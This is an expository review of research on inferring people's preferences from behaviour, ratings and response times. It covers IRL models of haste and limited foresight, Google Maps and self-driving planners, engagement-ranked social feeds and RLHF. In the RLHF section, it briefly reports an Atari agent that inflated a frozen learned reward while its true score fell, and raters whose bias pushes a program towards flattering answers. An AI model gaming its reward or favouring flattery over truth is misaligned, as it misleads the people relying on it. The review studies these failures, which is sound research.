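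In the last experiment, 50 people saw a character eat doughnuts twice and take Beth's detour to the café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the character prefers doughnuts. The program that includes temptation gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the people also thought so. This agreement is only weak evidence that the program's inferences match people's. With 50 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 67%, so people in general may be evenly split. The two percentages also measure different things, because if all 50 people had been 59% confident that the character preferred the café, all of them would have answered "café".

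The experiments show that many people look for explanations of choices rather than just counting them. But Alice and Beth have no real preferences, so the only standard was other people's guesses about them. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

The program also assumes that Alice really prefers the option with the higher total before discounting. It therefore treats her plan at the start of the walk, rather than her choice at the door, as her real preference. Most dieters would agree, but her route can't show that they are right. Skalse and Abate's proof about hyperbolic discounting implies that longer records often wouldn't identify the best course for her either.

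### Caution at a yellow light

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) replaced Boltzmann rationality with a model of how people respond to risk based on cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and may care more about losses than about equal gains. The model still uses the Boltzmann formula to predict choices, but applies it to these distorted values.

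In an online survey, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them $500, while stopping would make them late and cost them a different fine. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. People answered first with an eight-second limit and later with no limit. Most chose to stop at both levels of risk, with or without the time limit, although accelerating had the higher expected reward at 5%. This suggests that the time limit wasn't the main reason for their caution, but everyone answered the timed questions first, so practice could have hidden an effect. Having eight seconds to answer a survey question is also very different from having two seconds to steer.

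The risk model fitted these choices much better than the Boltzmann model. Kwon and colleagues report the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, which averaged −5.7 for the risk model and −3.3 for the Boltzmann model. If these are natural logarithms and drivers were about evenly split, predictions of the share who stopped would typically be off by 4 percentage points for the risk model and 14 for the Boltzmann model. The whole gain came from the 5% condition. A Boltzmann model can never predict that most people will choose the worse option, so its best possible prediction there is an even split.

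The risk model has five more parameters, and Kwon and colleagues appear to have scored both models on the same choices they used to fit them. They warn that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce.

In a second task, people and a robot arm stacked cups. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower. Ten people then built towers with the robot, choosing the stable one in 75% of trials. When the robot used the risk model, it reached for the wrong cup less often, and the pair finished sooner.

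This is good evidence that the model can help a robot to predict and cooperate with people, but not that it can infer their values, because Kwon and colleagues gave the robot the rewards. They also counted any choice with a lower expected reward as suboptimal. Someone who takes a certain 20 points over a gamble that averages 21 may be cautious, and someone who stops at a yellow light may think that running a red one is wrong. In the fitted model, the driver instead stops because they overestimate how likely the light is to turn red and how bad that would be. An observer who used the model to correct people's mistakes could therefore discard one of their values as an error.

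Laidlaw and Russell argue in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that choices made under uncertainty can help an observer infer preferences. For example, deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who has symptoms but has not been tested shows how the decision-maker weighs freedom against public health. If a perfectly accurate test were negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so the decision would not reveal how they make that trade-off.

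### Options that a person missed

Several of the drivers in the fog probably never saw the empty lane, and many of the hurried seminary students didn't realise that the man in the doorway might need help. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) models cases like these. The observer in the model infers both the person's reward and their construal, the simplified picture of the situation that they used to plan. An observer who ignores the construal might conclude that a pedestrian standing in a bike lane wants to be hit by a bicycle, when the pedestrian may not know that it is a bike lane.

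In Rane and colleagues' main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. In some places she can reach the bakery only by cutting through unlocked buildings, but she doesn't realise they are unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. They turned this into three grids, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. A simulated walker who preferred pink but didn't notice the shortcuts reached the pink goal in only one grid. Standard IRL confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint model inferred a preference for pink.

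The joint model could do this because the walker could reach pink without a shortcut in one of the grids. Like the empty lane in the driving experiment, that grid showed behaviour when the suspected limitation made no difference. If pink had been out of reach in every grid, the walker would have taken much the same route whichever goal they preferred.

Rane and colleagues also showed the routes to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% correctly said that the walker preferred pink, and in each of the three easier cases at least 98% were right. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and 0.757 with standard IRL's, but each correlation is based on only four cases, so the difference means little. The 70% is better evidence, although the instructions made the task easier. They told people that walkers always pick their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and that some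 walkers might not notice the shortcuts. This gave people most of a behavioural model, which someone watching real pedestrians would not be given.

The researchers had set the walkers' preferences, so they could check the method's answers against those preferences and not just against behaviour. With real people, the method assumes that a person's values are what they would choose if they noticed every option. That assumption is sensible for someone who doesn't claim a benefit because they have never heard of it. But a machine could misuse it to dismiss any choice it didn't predict as a failure to notice a better option.

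### How far ahead a person thought

A person who plays a bad move may have stopped thinking too soon. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of thinking as a hidden quantity and infer it from behaviour:

P(action) = sum over budgets b of P(b) × P(action | reward, b steps of thinking)

Under Boltzmann rationality, the chance of a mistake depends only on how much worse the other option is, but in this model it also depends on how hard the better option is to find. Someone who always heads for the better exit in a simple maze but settles for a worse one in a complicated maze probably can't search far enough, so a helper could give them a hint. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly model people as planning a little, acting, and then planning again.

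Jacob and colleagues tested their model on three tasks. The figures give the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task | Comparison model | Thinking-time model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walkers in a maze, next step | 20 | 44 |
| Human chess players grouped by time limit, next move | 43.6 | 44.2 |
| Human speakers grouped by skill, intended colour | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Human speakers grouped by difficulty, intended colour | 83.5 | 82.7 |

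The large gain in the first row came from walkers that the researchers had programmed to follow their model. In chess, the inferred amount of search rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time allowed. The program inferred this from the moves alone, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to model haste. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, so the chess result is about people's limits rather than their goals.

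The colour task was the only one in which the researchers could check their inferences against real people's aims. Each speaker had to describe one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out, and the researchers knew which colour it was. A model that ignored how much the speakers reasoned about their partners scored 83.3%, and the thinking-time model, which allowed for that reasoning, gained almost nothing over it. Jacob and colleagues point out that there was little room for improvement, because even the simplest model could compare all three colours.

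All these models treat an action as a mistake if the person would have chosen differently after more thought. This is close to the idea of a considered judgement only if the person's goal stays the same as they think. A chess player who thinks for longer still wants to win, but someone who thinks for longer about their career may decide they want something else.

People also improve with practice. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found in simulations that an observer who mistook a learner for someone with fixed habits did barely better than guessing. Modelling the person as a learner usually solved this problem, even when the details of the model were wrong.

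### Fast answers and strong preferences

Because close choices take longer, response times may show how strong a preference is. The usual model is drift diffusion, in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a barrier at +a or −a, and the person then chooses. The evidence drifts at a speed u, the difference in value between the options. A higher barrier means a more cautious person. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple consequence of this model:

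u / a = average choice / average decision time

Each choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. The table applies the model to four coffee drinkers, with time in arbitrary units.

| Preference for fresh coffee (u) | Caution (a) | Chooses fresh | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

A month of choices would hardly distinguish the second drinker from the third, but the third decides twice as fast as the second. The second and fourth choose identically, because choices depend only on a multiplied by u. This is the same problem as separating β from the scale of the rewards. Response times can solve it, since the fourth drinker takes four times as long as the second to decide. Using them this way assumes that evidence is equally noisy for everyone.

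Li and colleagues found that using decision times made it easier to identify a person's favourite option in simulations based on three sets of human data. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and used it to simulate choices and times, so the simulated people followed the model exactly. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds a training method in which small errors in the timing model don't bias the inferred reward.

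More recent work applies the idea to crowds of anonymous raters, whose choices developers use to train language models. Suppose 80% of raters slightly prefer answer A (u = 1) and 20% strongly prefer answer B (u = −6). With a = 1, about 70% of the choices favour A, although the average preference is −0.4, which favours B. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times can recover this average even if each rater answers only once. Dividing the average choice by the average time would still favour A in this example, so they weight each answer separately, giving very fast answers more weight. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system that sees only choices can't adapt to every new person's reward, and that response times remove this obstacle.

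Echenique and colleagues explicitly make the normative assumption that the goal is to maximise average utility, which means weighing one person's strong feelings against other people's mild ones. They also assume that all raters are equally cautious. If some raters are naturally quick, the method gives them more influence than those who prefer to read twice before answering.

Real response times have been less helpful. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ranked response times within each rater's answers, to avoid comparing quick people with slow ones. With simulated times, the method matched the standard one using 61–83% of the data, but it performed poorly with real times from 227 raters of language-model answers. They suggest that the raters' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the link between speed and preference. Agreement between raters was a better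 measure of preference strength, and improved the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points.

Response times may be least reliable in the cases where IRL most needs extra evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, hurrying lowers the barrier, which affects choices in the same way as lowering β. This can't explain why so few late students helped the man in the doorway. Weakness of will is also a problem, because someone who hits snooze within a second would appear to strongly prefer staying in bed.

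### Teaching a machine that is watching

Another approach is to change the situation so that people's behaviour becomes more informative. Russell's assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative IRL, are based on this idea. The person and the machine share one reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the person may accept a worse immediate result to teach the machine about the reward.

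Suppose the patient coffee drinker's grinder is broken this morning, and the extra effort of grinding by hand lowers the value of fresh coffee by 3, to 3.2. Instant is worth 4.4, so a person acting alone would make instant. But from tomorrow the grinder will work again, and a robot will make the coffee for 100 days. If the robot infers that its owner prefers instant, the owner loses 1.8 each day, or 180 in total. Grinding by hand today loses only 1.2 compared with making instant, so a good teacher would grind.

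The robot also has to know that its owner is teaching it. If it assumed that the owner was just making coffee, it would conclude that fresh coffee was worth at least the extra effort of hand grinding, and overestimate how much the owner likes it. Assistance games therefore still need a model of human behaviour, in this case of how people teach.

Teaching a machine could bring people's behaviour closer to their considered judgement. Someone who presses snooze every morning probably wouldn't teach a robot to let them sleep in. However, this approach assumes that the person knows what they want and can demonstrate it, and that the machine should maximise whatever they are trying to teach. It also doesn't help with recordings of people who didn't know that a machine was learning from them, or who had no time to teach, such as a driver with two seconds to avoid a crash.

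### Robots that ask

People may also teach badly because they don't know what the machine has misunderstood. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup's distance from the laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just concentrating on the cup.

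Merker and colleagues gave each feature of the task its own noise parameter:

P(movement) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + …)

Here f is the feature's total over the movement, w is its weight in the reward and β is how carefully the person attended to it. If β is zero for distance to the laptop, any value of w fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, and compares this variation with that in demonstrations by simulated people who did or didn't attend to those features. It then reports uncertainty about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations.

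In a test with a real robot arm, 12 people demonstrated how to carry a mug. The researchers told them to keep it upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics, so that they could check the results against a known reward. The robot asked for help in three ways. The second column gives the average change in the quality of the movements chosen using the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst available movements.

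| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Change |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed the movement it would make | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

People who knew they were teaching the robot made the result slightly worse on average, unless the robot told them what it needed to learn. After seeing the robot's planned movement, they were often wrong about what it had learned incorrectly.

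The gain of about 2% of the range depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming the laptop, it could assume that the person was concentrating on the laptop and give that feature more weight. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The question was still useful, because the robot wouldn't otherwise have known which feature to weight. But the robot always named the right feature, so its ability to find gaps in real people's demonstrations remains untested. The questions also didn't detectably reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 participants liked this version best.

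Somebody also has to decide what the robot may ask about. In some of the simulations, the language model GPT-5.2 chose the features that a typical person would consider necessary for the task, so the robot might never ask a person about an unusual concern. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could ask whether a feature matters before asking for a demonstration. It would then learn from what people say they want as well as from how they move.

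## Systems in use that learn from recorded behaviour

Some companies learn from the recorded behaviour of millions of people, whereas experiments on inferring real people's preferences seldom involve more than a hundred. Google Maps has used IRL to recommend routes, and at least two developers of self-driving vehicles have used it to teach a driving style. Social media companies use a different method, ranking posts by predicting what each person will click on or watch, but it also assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want.

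### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how researchers scaled up the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues had tried on 25 taxi drivers. They used about 110 million trips to train a reward for a network of 200 million road segments. The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and the researchers removed any with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths. They measured how often the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the route a person took.

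| How the program chose the route | Driving, worldwide | Scooters and mopeds, test cities |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties, such as for unpaved roads | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Learned reward | 49.6% | 55.6% |

*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), Google's own account of the work, reports improvements of 15.9% and 24.1% over the hand-set penalties. These are relative gains, equal to about 7 and 11 percentage points. The standard is strict because a single different turn counts as a failure.

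The way the researchers modelled drivers' mistakes hardly mattered, as long as they allowed for some. In tests in nine cities, models that allowed random choices at every turn, at the next turn only, or at the next ten turns matched 50.1%, 49.9% and 50.3% of car trips, respectively. A model that allowed no random choices matched 46.8%. In the driving simulators, by contrast, changing the behavioural model could reverse the sign of the inferred value.

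The most accurate version gave every road segment its own adjustable reward. In Nottingham, Maps had treated a road as private because it had a gate, and had sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it, so the program learned to give the gated segment a large positive reward. This reward improves the route by cancelling a penalty that came from a mistake in the map. It doesn't describe anyone's preferences, since drivers presumably don't value the gate itself. The walker's odd weights likewise predicted their trips to work without describing their tastes.

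The learned reward also transfers easily to new trips, because a road segment's reward is the same wherever the driver is going. Google can therefore calculate each segment's reward once and then quickly search for the best route to any destination.

Route choice suits the assumption well. People drive the same roads repeatedly, have time to choose a route, and find out whether it was slow. Few would say they were wrong to prefer paved roads. Even so, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* acknowledges that the program will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' preferences. One likely reason is that people using navigation already see a suggested route and some simply follow it, so the recorded trips partly reflect the routes Maps suggested.

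### Everyday driving

Motional, a self-driving car company, has used IRL to make its cars drive more like people. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) built DriveIRL, the first learned planner to drive a car through dense city traffic using IRL. They trained it on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. It drove comfortably, but the safety driver had to take over several times.

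*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by adding a search program, which proposes several paths that should be safe. On one path, the car might slow down gradually behind the car in front, while on another it might brake late and hard. A neural network then scores each path, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

Tomov and colleagues trained the network by maximum-entropy IRL on 1,360 hours of expert driving. The training adjusts the scores so that the path closest to the expert's becomes more probable, and it leaves out any path that would have hit someone. The learned reward therefore mostly affects comfort and style. They leave safety mainly to the search because dangerous moments are rare in recordings of normal driving. The simulator experiments suggest another reason, that a swerve made in two seconds is poor evidence of what the driver values.

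The system was tested on more than 500 miles of public roads. It did better overall than the planners it was compared with, but that distance is too short to show much about rare crashes. The system also handled only speed and following distance, which are among the most practised parts of driving.

Aurora's self-driving trucks have gone beyond road tests into commercial use. In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) describes how the trucks also generate many possible movements and rank them with a reward learned from expert drivers by maximum-entropy IRL. Engineers add fixed rules for rare events, such as a vehicle going the wrong way on a motorway, where even experts may have no experience and make mistakes. They also label the better choices in virtual tests. According to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, the system had driven nearly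 440,000 miles without a driver before the company's newest trucks arrived. Aurora unveiled those trucks in July 2026 and planned to have 200 by the end of the year (Transport Topics, *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, 2026). The mileage shows that a system containing a learned reward can work commercially, but not how much of the good driving comes from the reward and how much from the rules.

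Both companies learn from expert drivers rather than from all drivers. Bagnell writes that people are generally good drivers when they are well trained, focused and attentive, but that fewer and fewer of them seem to be. The companies have already decided what good driving is when they choose whom to learn from. That decision is a normative assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed every method needs, and it is fairly uncontroversial. It would be much harder to agree on whose behaviour a machine should study to learn how to be a good friend.

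### Ranking posts by predicted clicks

Social media companies learn from all their users because they have no equivalent of the expert driver. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, watching a video and staying for at least two minutes. According to a 2021 New York Times report, TikTok's system combined predictions of likes, comments and viewing time. A company that ranks posts by predicted engagement is using engagement as if it were the reward, although neither description includes inferring a reward.

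*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gives people what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

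| What participants reported | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents in the tweet | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users' answers showed only a very slight preference for the engagement ranking overall, and the opposite preference for political tweets. Someone who judged by time spent would have concluded that users clearly preferred the engagement ranking, because Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with it. Engagement was therefore some guide to what people wanted, but it was worst for political tweets, where the ranking increased anger most.

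Milli and colleagues also built each person an alternative feed from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the person most wanted. This feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Many people might think, on reflection, that they ought to hear from their opponents, but a quick yes or no to a tweet doesn't capture that. In another version, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side, but the researchers supplied the judgement that hostility is bad.

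Half of the available tweets had been selected for engagement, so a feed built from everything on Twitter might look different. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. Twitter has since become X and may have changed how it ranks tweets.

### Quick choices and deliberate ones

If hurried behaviour is a worse guide to people's values than unhurried behaviour, a program that learns from it should make worse recommendations. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by studying prejudice. They asked 981 people to pick four films from a list in which each film was recommended by a stranger whose name suggested a race and sex. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the names carried no information about the films. In half the conditions people had 15 minutes to choose, and in the other half they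 had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

Hurried people were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone of their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried people. The researchers then trained one program on each set of choices to predict which film a person would pick, without inferring a reward. The program trained on hurried choices ranked films from the person's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

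Ranking can turn a small difference in choices into a large difference in position. For example, suppose people choose 21% of the films that their own group recommends and 18% of the rest. A program that ranks films by these rates alone will put every film the group recommends above all the others.

The experiment is weaker evidence about haste than it seems, because the gap between 3.1 and 1.4 points is not statistically significant if the two estimates are about equally precise. In a second experiment with 753 white men, the preference for their own group was no larger under time pressure (0.5 points, compared with 0.8 without it), and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The program trained on the hurried choices still favoured the men's own group more than the one trained on unhurried choices did (3.3 places, compared with 1.9), but the choices don't show that haste made the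 men more biased. In July 2025, Agan (2025) registered a new online experiment on the idea, also titled *Automating Automaticity*.

Agan and colleagues then compared two parts of Facebook. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people mostly scroll past without much thought. People You May Know suggests new friends, a choice that people in a separate survey said they made more carefully. In the study, 662 American users shared their screens with the researchers and rated posts from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. The researchers detected no such difference in the friend suggestions of 436 users. The pattern was similar among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims.

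A difference of 1.19 places in a list of 60 was enough to put the least wanted quarter of own-group posts above the second-least wanted quarter of other posts. Posts one quarter higher in how much the user wanted them therefore seem to have ranked only about one place higher, which suggests that News Feed's order had little to do with what users said they wanted.

This comparison fits the theory that programs learn prejudices users don't endorse when they learn from quick behaviour. It can't establish that speed was the cause, because the two parts of Facebook do different jobs and nobody outside the company knows exactly how either works. The researchers also asked a different question about suggested friends. They asked how familiar these people were, rather than how much the user wanted to add them.

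People's slow, careful choices aren't always less partisan than their quick ones. Ranking by stated preference would have reduced favouritism by race and religion on Facebook, but on Twitter it removed tweets from political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that some political favouritism is deliberate, in which case a designer who used slow choices to correct quick ones would preserve it.

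Agan and colleagues propose two such corrections. A company could survey a small sample of users, learn which kinds of post people click on more or less than they say they want to, and adjust the ranking for everyone. Or it could compare a quick behaviour, such as hovering over a post, with a slower one, such as writing a comment, and extrapolate to what people would do with still more thought. The second method needs no survey, but it assumes that more thought would continue to change people's behaviour in the same direction.

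### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses an example like the following to introduce a model of how people use online platforms. A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could reasonably conclude that the guest would like more, but the guest may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has a reflective self and an impulsive self. Suppose the user is watching short videos. Each video is worth v to the reflective self until that self has had enough, and watching it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each video, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self never thinks ahead. With probability p, a video makes it watch another at once, whatever the reflective self wants.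 They call p moreishness.

A visit therefore has two parts. The reflective self wants an average of 1/(1 − q) videos and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, each of which loses W. This gives

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected welfare is below zero, the reflective self doesn't open the app. In the table, v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.75 and p = 0 unless shown otherwise.

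| Videos on offer | Videos watched per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 4 |
| More interesting (q = 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish (p = 0.5) | 5 | 3 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.75) | 7 | 1 |
| Irresistible (p = 0.9) | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |
| Padded out (v = 1.2, q = 0.9) | 10 | 2 |

In the second and third rows, the company sees visits grow from four videos to five. The user is better off in one case and worse off in the other, but the company can't tell which from the length of the visit. A company that kept making its videos more moreish would see visits grow to eight videos, at which point the user gains nothing from them. If it went further, its most engaged users would suddenly quit. In the last row, visit length is misleading even though impulse plays no part. That row could describe someone who has to watch ten slow videos to learn what one good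 one could have taught them.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, and it still fails because it treats engagement as welfare. But they also prove that engagement is a good guide to welfare if nothing on offer is very hard to stop consuming and everything is about equally valuable. Route choice is probably closer to this case, since few people drive farther than they want to out of compulsion.

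The model isn't an IRL algorithm, although a designer could use it as the behavioural model in one. The length of a visit is only one number, but the model has three unknowns, so the designer would need other evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after a visit how satisfied they are. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit and then falls, the videos are probably both valuable and moreish. The company could also ask how long people meant to stay. In the third row, the user wanted four videos and watched five. But eliminating unwanted viewing would be a poor target by itself, because the easiest way to achieve it is to drive the user away.

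In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so returning to the app is better evidence of welfare than staying on it. This assumption may be too generous, since real people also open apps on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, much as Evans and colleagues treated Alice's plan to go to the café as her real preference.

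### What usage records leave out

The audits can't distinguish a mistaken inference from a different aim, because either could produce the same feed. Twitter may have misread people's clicks while trying to show them what they valued, or it may have wanted their attention for its advertisers. Kleinberg and colleagues used a model to prove that good intentions wouldn't be enough, but they didn't show that any company had good intentions. Evidence from inside the companies would help, such as whether they kept a change that increased viewing after surveys had shown that users disliked it.

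The people in the records are also not a random sample. A user who quits in disgust leaves no further clicks, so a company that averages over its current users will have the least data on those it has served worst. On Twitter, the ranking also influences whom people choose to follow. Milli and colleagues compared the ranked feed with recent tweets from the accounts people followed, so their comparison feed was partly a product of the ranking they were testing.

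None of these studies measured considered judgements. Google compared its routes with the ones people drove, whether or not they were later glad they had taken them. The Twitter and Facebook researchers asked people what they wanted, but only about one post at a time, for 20 to 60 posts in a row. Someone could want to see each of those posts and still think afterwards that they should have spent the evening differently.

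## Surveys and ratings: asking people what they value

The obvious way to find out what people think they should have done is to ask them. Developers of language models already collect people's judgements on a large scale, by paying them to compare model outputs. But learning from people's responses also needs a behavioural model, and it can go wrong in some of the same ways as learning from their actions.

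### Why asking can work better than watching

Actions are often an inefficient way for people to communicate what they want. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that it is much easier for someone to say they would like coffee at eight every morning than to make it at eight for several days while a machine watches. The person can also explain what the demonstrations leave unclear, such as whether they care about the time or just happened to be awake.

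Leike and colleagues also assume that, for many tasks, people find it easier to judge a result than to produce it. A demonstrator has to know which actions lead to a good result, while a judge only has to recognise one. The machine can work out how to reach it, and so may become better at the task than the judge. Judging is therefore promising for emergencies. A driver in the fog had two seconds to see five pedestrians and steer around them, whereas someone watching a recording only has to say which outcome was better. In the school-bus experiment, only half of the sixteen drivers had done what they later called most ethical.

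The assumption fails where results are hard to assess, such as the long-term effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. Leike and colleagues propose training simpler assistants to help the person judging there. If the machine's task were to write a fantasy novel, one assistant could summarise the plot while another checked the grammar. They leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate.

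### How a program learns from ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for language models, has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. A program finds the reward function that best explains thousands of these picks.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write answers with a high reward.

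The second step usually relies on this formula, in which r is the reward for an answer:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)))

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains that researchers extended the Boltzmann rationality model from people's actions to their stated comparisons between two options. Learning from ratings therefore makes the same assumption about people's mistakes as much of inverse reinforcement learning.

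Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. With β = 1, the program infers that A is worth ln 4 = 1.39 more than B. If 80% also prefer B to C, A must be worth 2.77 more than C, and the program predicts that 94% of raters will prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of rewards fits all three results, and the program can only approximate them. This can happen when raters judge one pair by accuracy and another by friendliness.

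Raters' choices don't record their reasons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. If 80% of raters reject one answer because it is a lie, and 80% reject another because it is too long, the program scores the rejected answer 1.39 lower in both cases.

Developers could ask people for scores instead of comparisons, but people are generally bad at training machines that way. According to Leike and colleagues, they often reward steps towards the goal as well as the goal itself, and their scores depend on how the machine currently behaves. Similarly, a dog owner praises a puppy for sitting but expects it of the same dog a year later.

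Video games offer a way to check a reward learned from people's preferences, because researchers can compare it with the game's score. Leike and colleagues describe work by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who learned rewards this way in nine Atari games. The learned reward followed the real score closely in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. When the researchers froze one learned reward and trained a new agent on it, the agent kept increasing the learned reward while its real score fell sharply. Collecting new ratings during training lets people correct this behaviour if they notice it.

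### Raters who are hurried or mistaken

Haste can change a rating as well as an action. In the Danish laboratory experiment on self-driving cars, participants made choices much like a rater's. Among those who imagined themselves as observers, 39% of quick choices and 50% of slow ones were to sacrifice the pedestrians. A program with β = 1 would infer from the quick choices a preference of 0.45 for sparing the pedestrians, and from the slow choices no preference.

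Raters may also share a misconception. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers ratings that are biased on a fraction α of questions. On those questions the votes lean one way by ε, so ε = 0.1 means a split of 60 to 40. If γ is the value at stake, Gaikwad's theorem is that no method using n ratings can guarantee an expected loss below

(γ / 4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε)

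and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. With α = 5% and ε = 0.1, κ is 0.081, so reducing this limit to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 1,100 ratings. If someone could flag the biased questions, about 230 ratings of those alone would bring the loss down to 1% of γ, although finding them would mean going through some 4,600 questions.

These figures are too optimistic for raters who are actually misled. The proof compares two possible worlds in which opposite answers are better, and assumes that the votes lean in opposite directions too. But by Gaikwad's definition, raters in one of those worlds lean towards the worse answer, so the votes would be the same in both. If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer whether or not it is true, ten thousand votes will make the program more confident that the flattering answer is better. Flagging such questions helps if someone then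 provides a better judgement, such as an expert's, but not if the same people vote again.

### Judgements in the light of reasons

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect direct answers to reflect mainly fast, heuristic thinking, and would prefer a combination of fast and slow thinking. They suggest asking people whether they prefer A or B in light of a particular argument, instead of just whether they prefer A or B. For example, someone might choose Bali over Alaska for a holiday, then change their mind on learning that their passport won't arrive in time.

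Irving and Askell propose finding the arguments that matter through a debate between two AI systems, with a human judge. In their example, one system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first raises the problem of getting a passport, the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The judge has to follow the argument about the passport but doesn't need to have thought of it. Irving and Askell hope that honest arguments will usually win because they are more consistent with each other and with facts that the judge can check.

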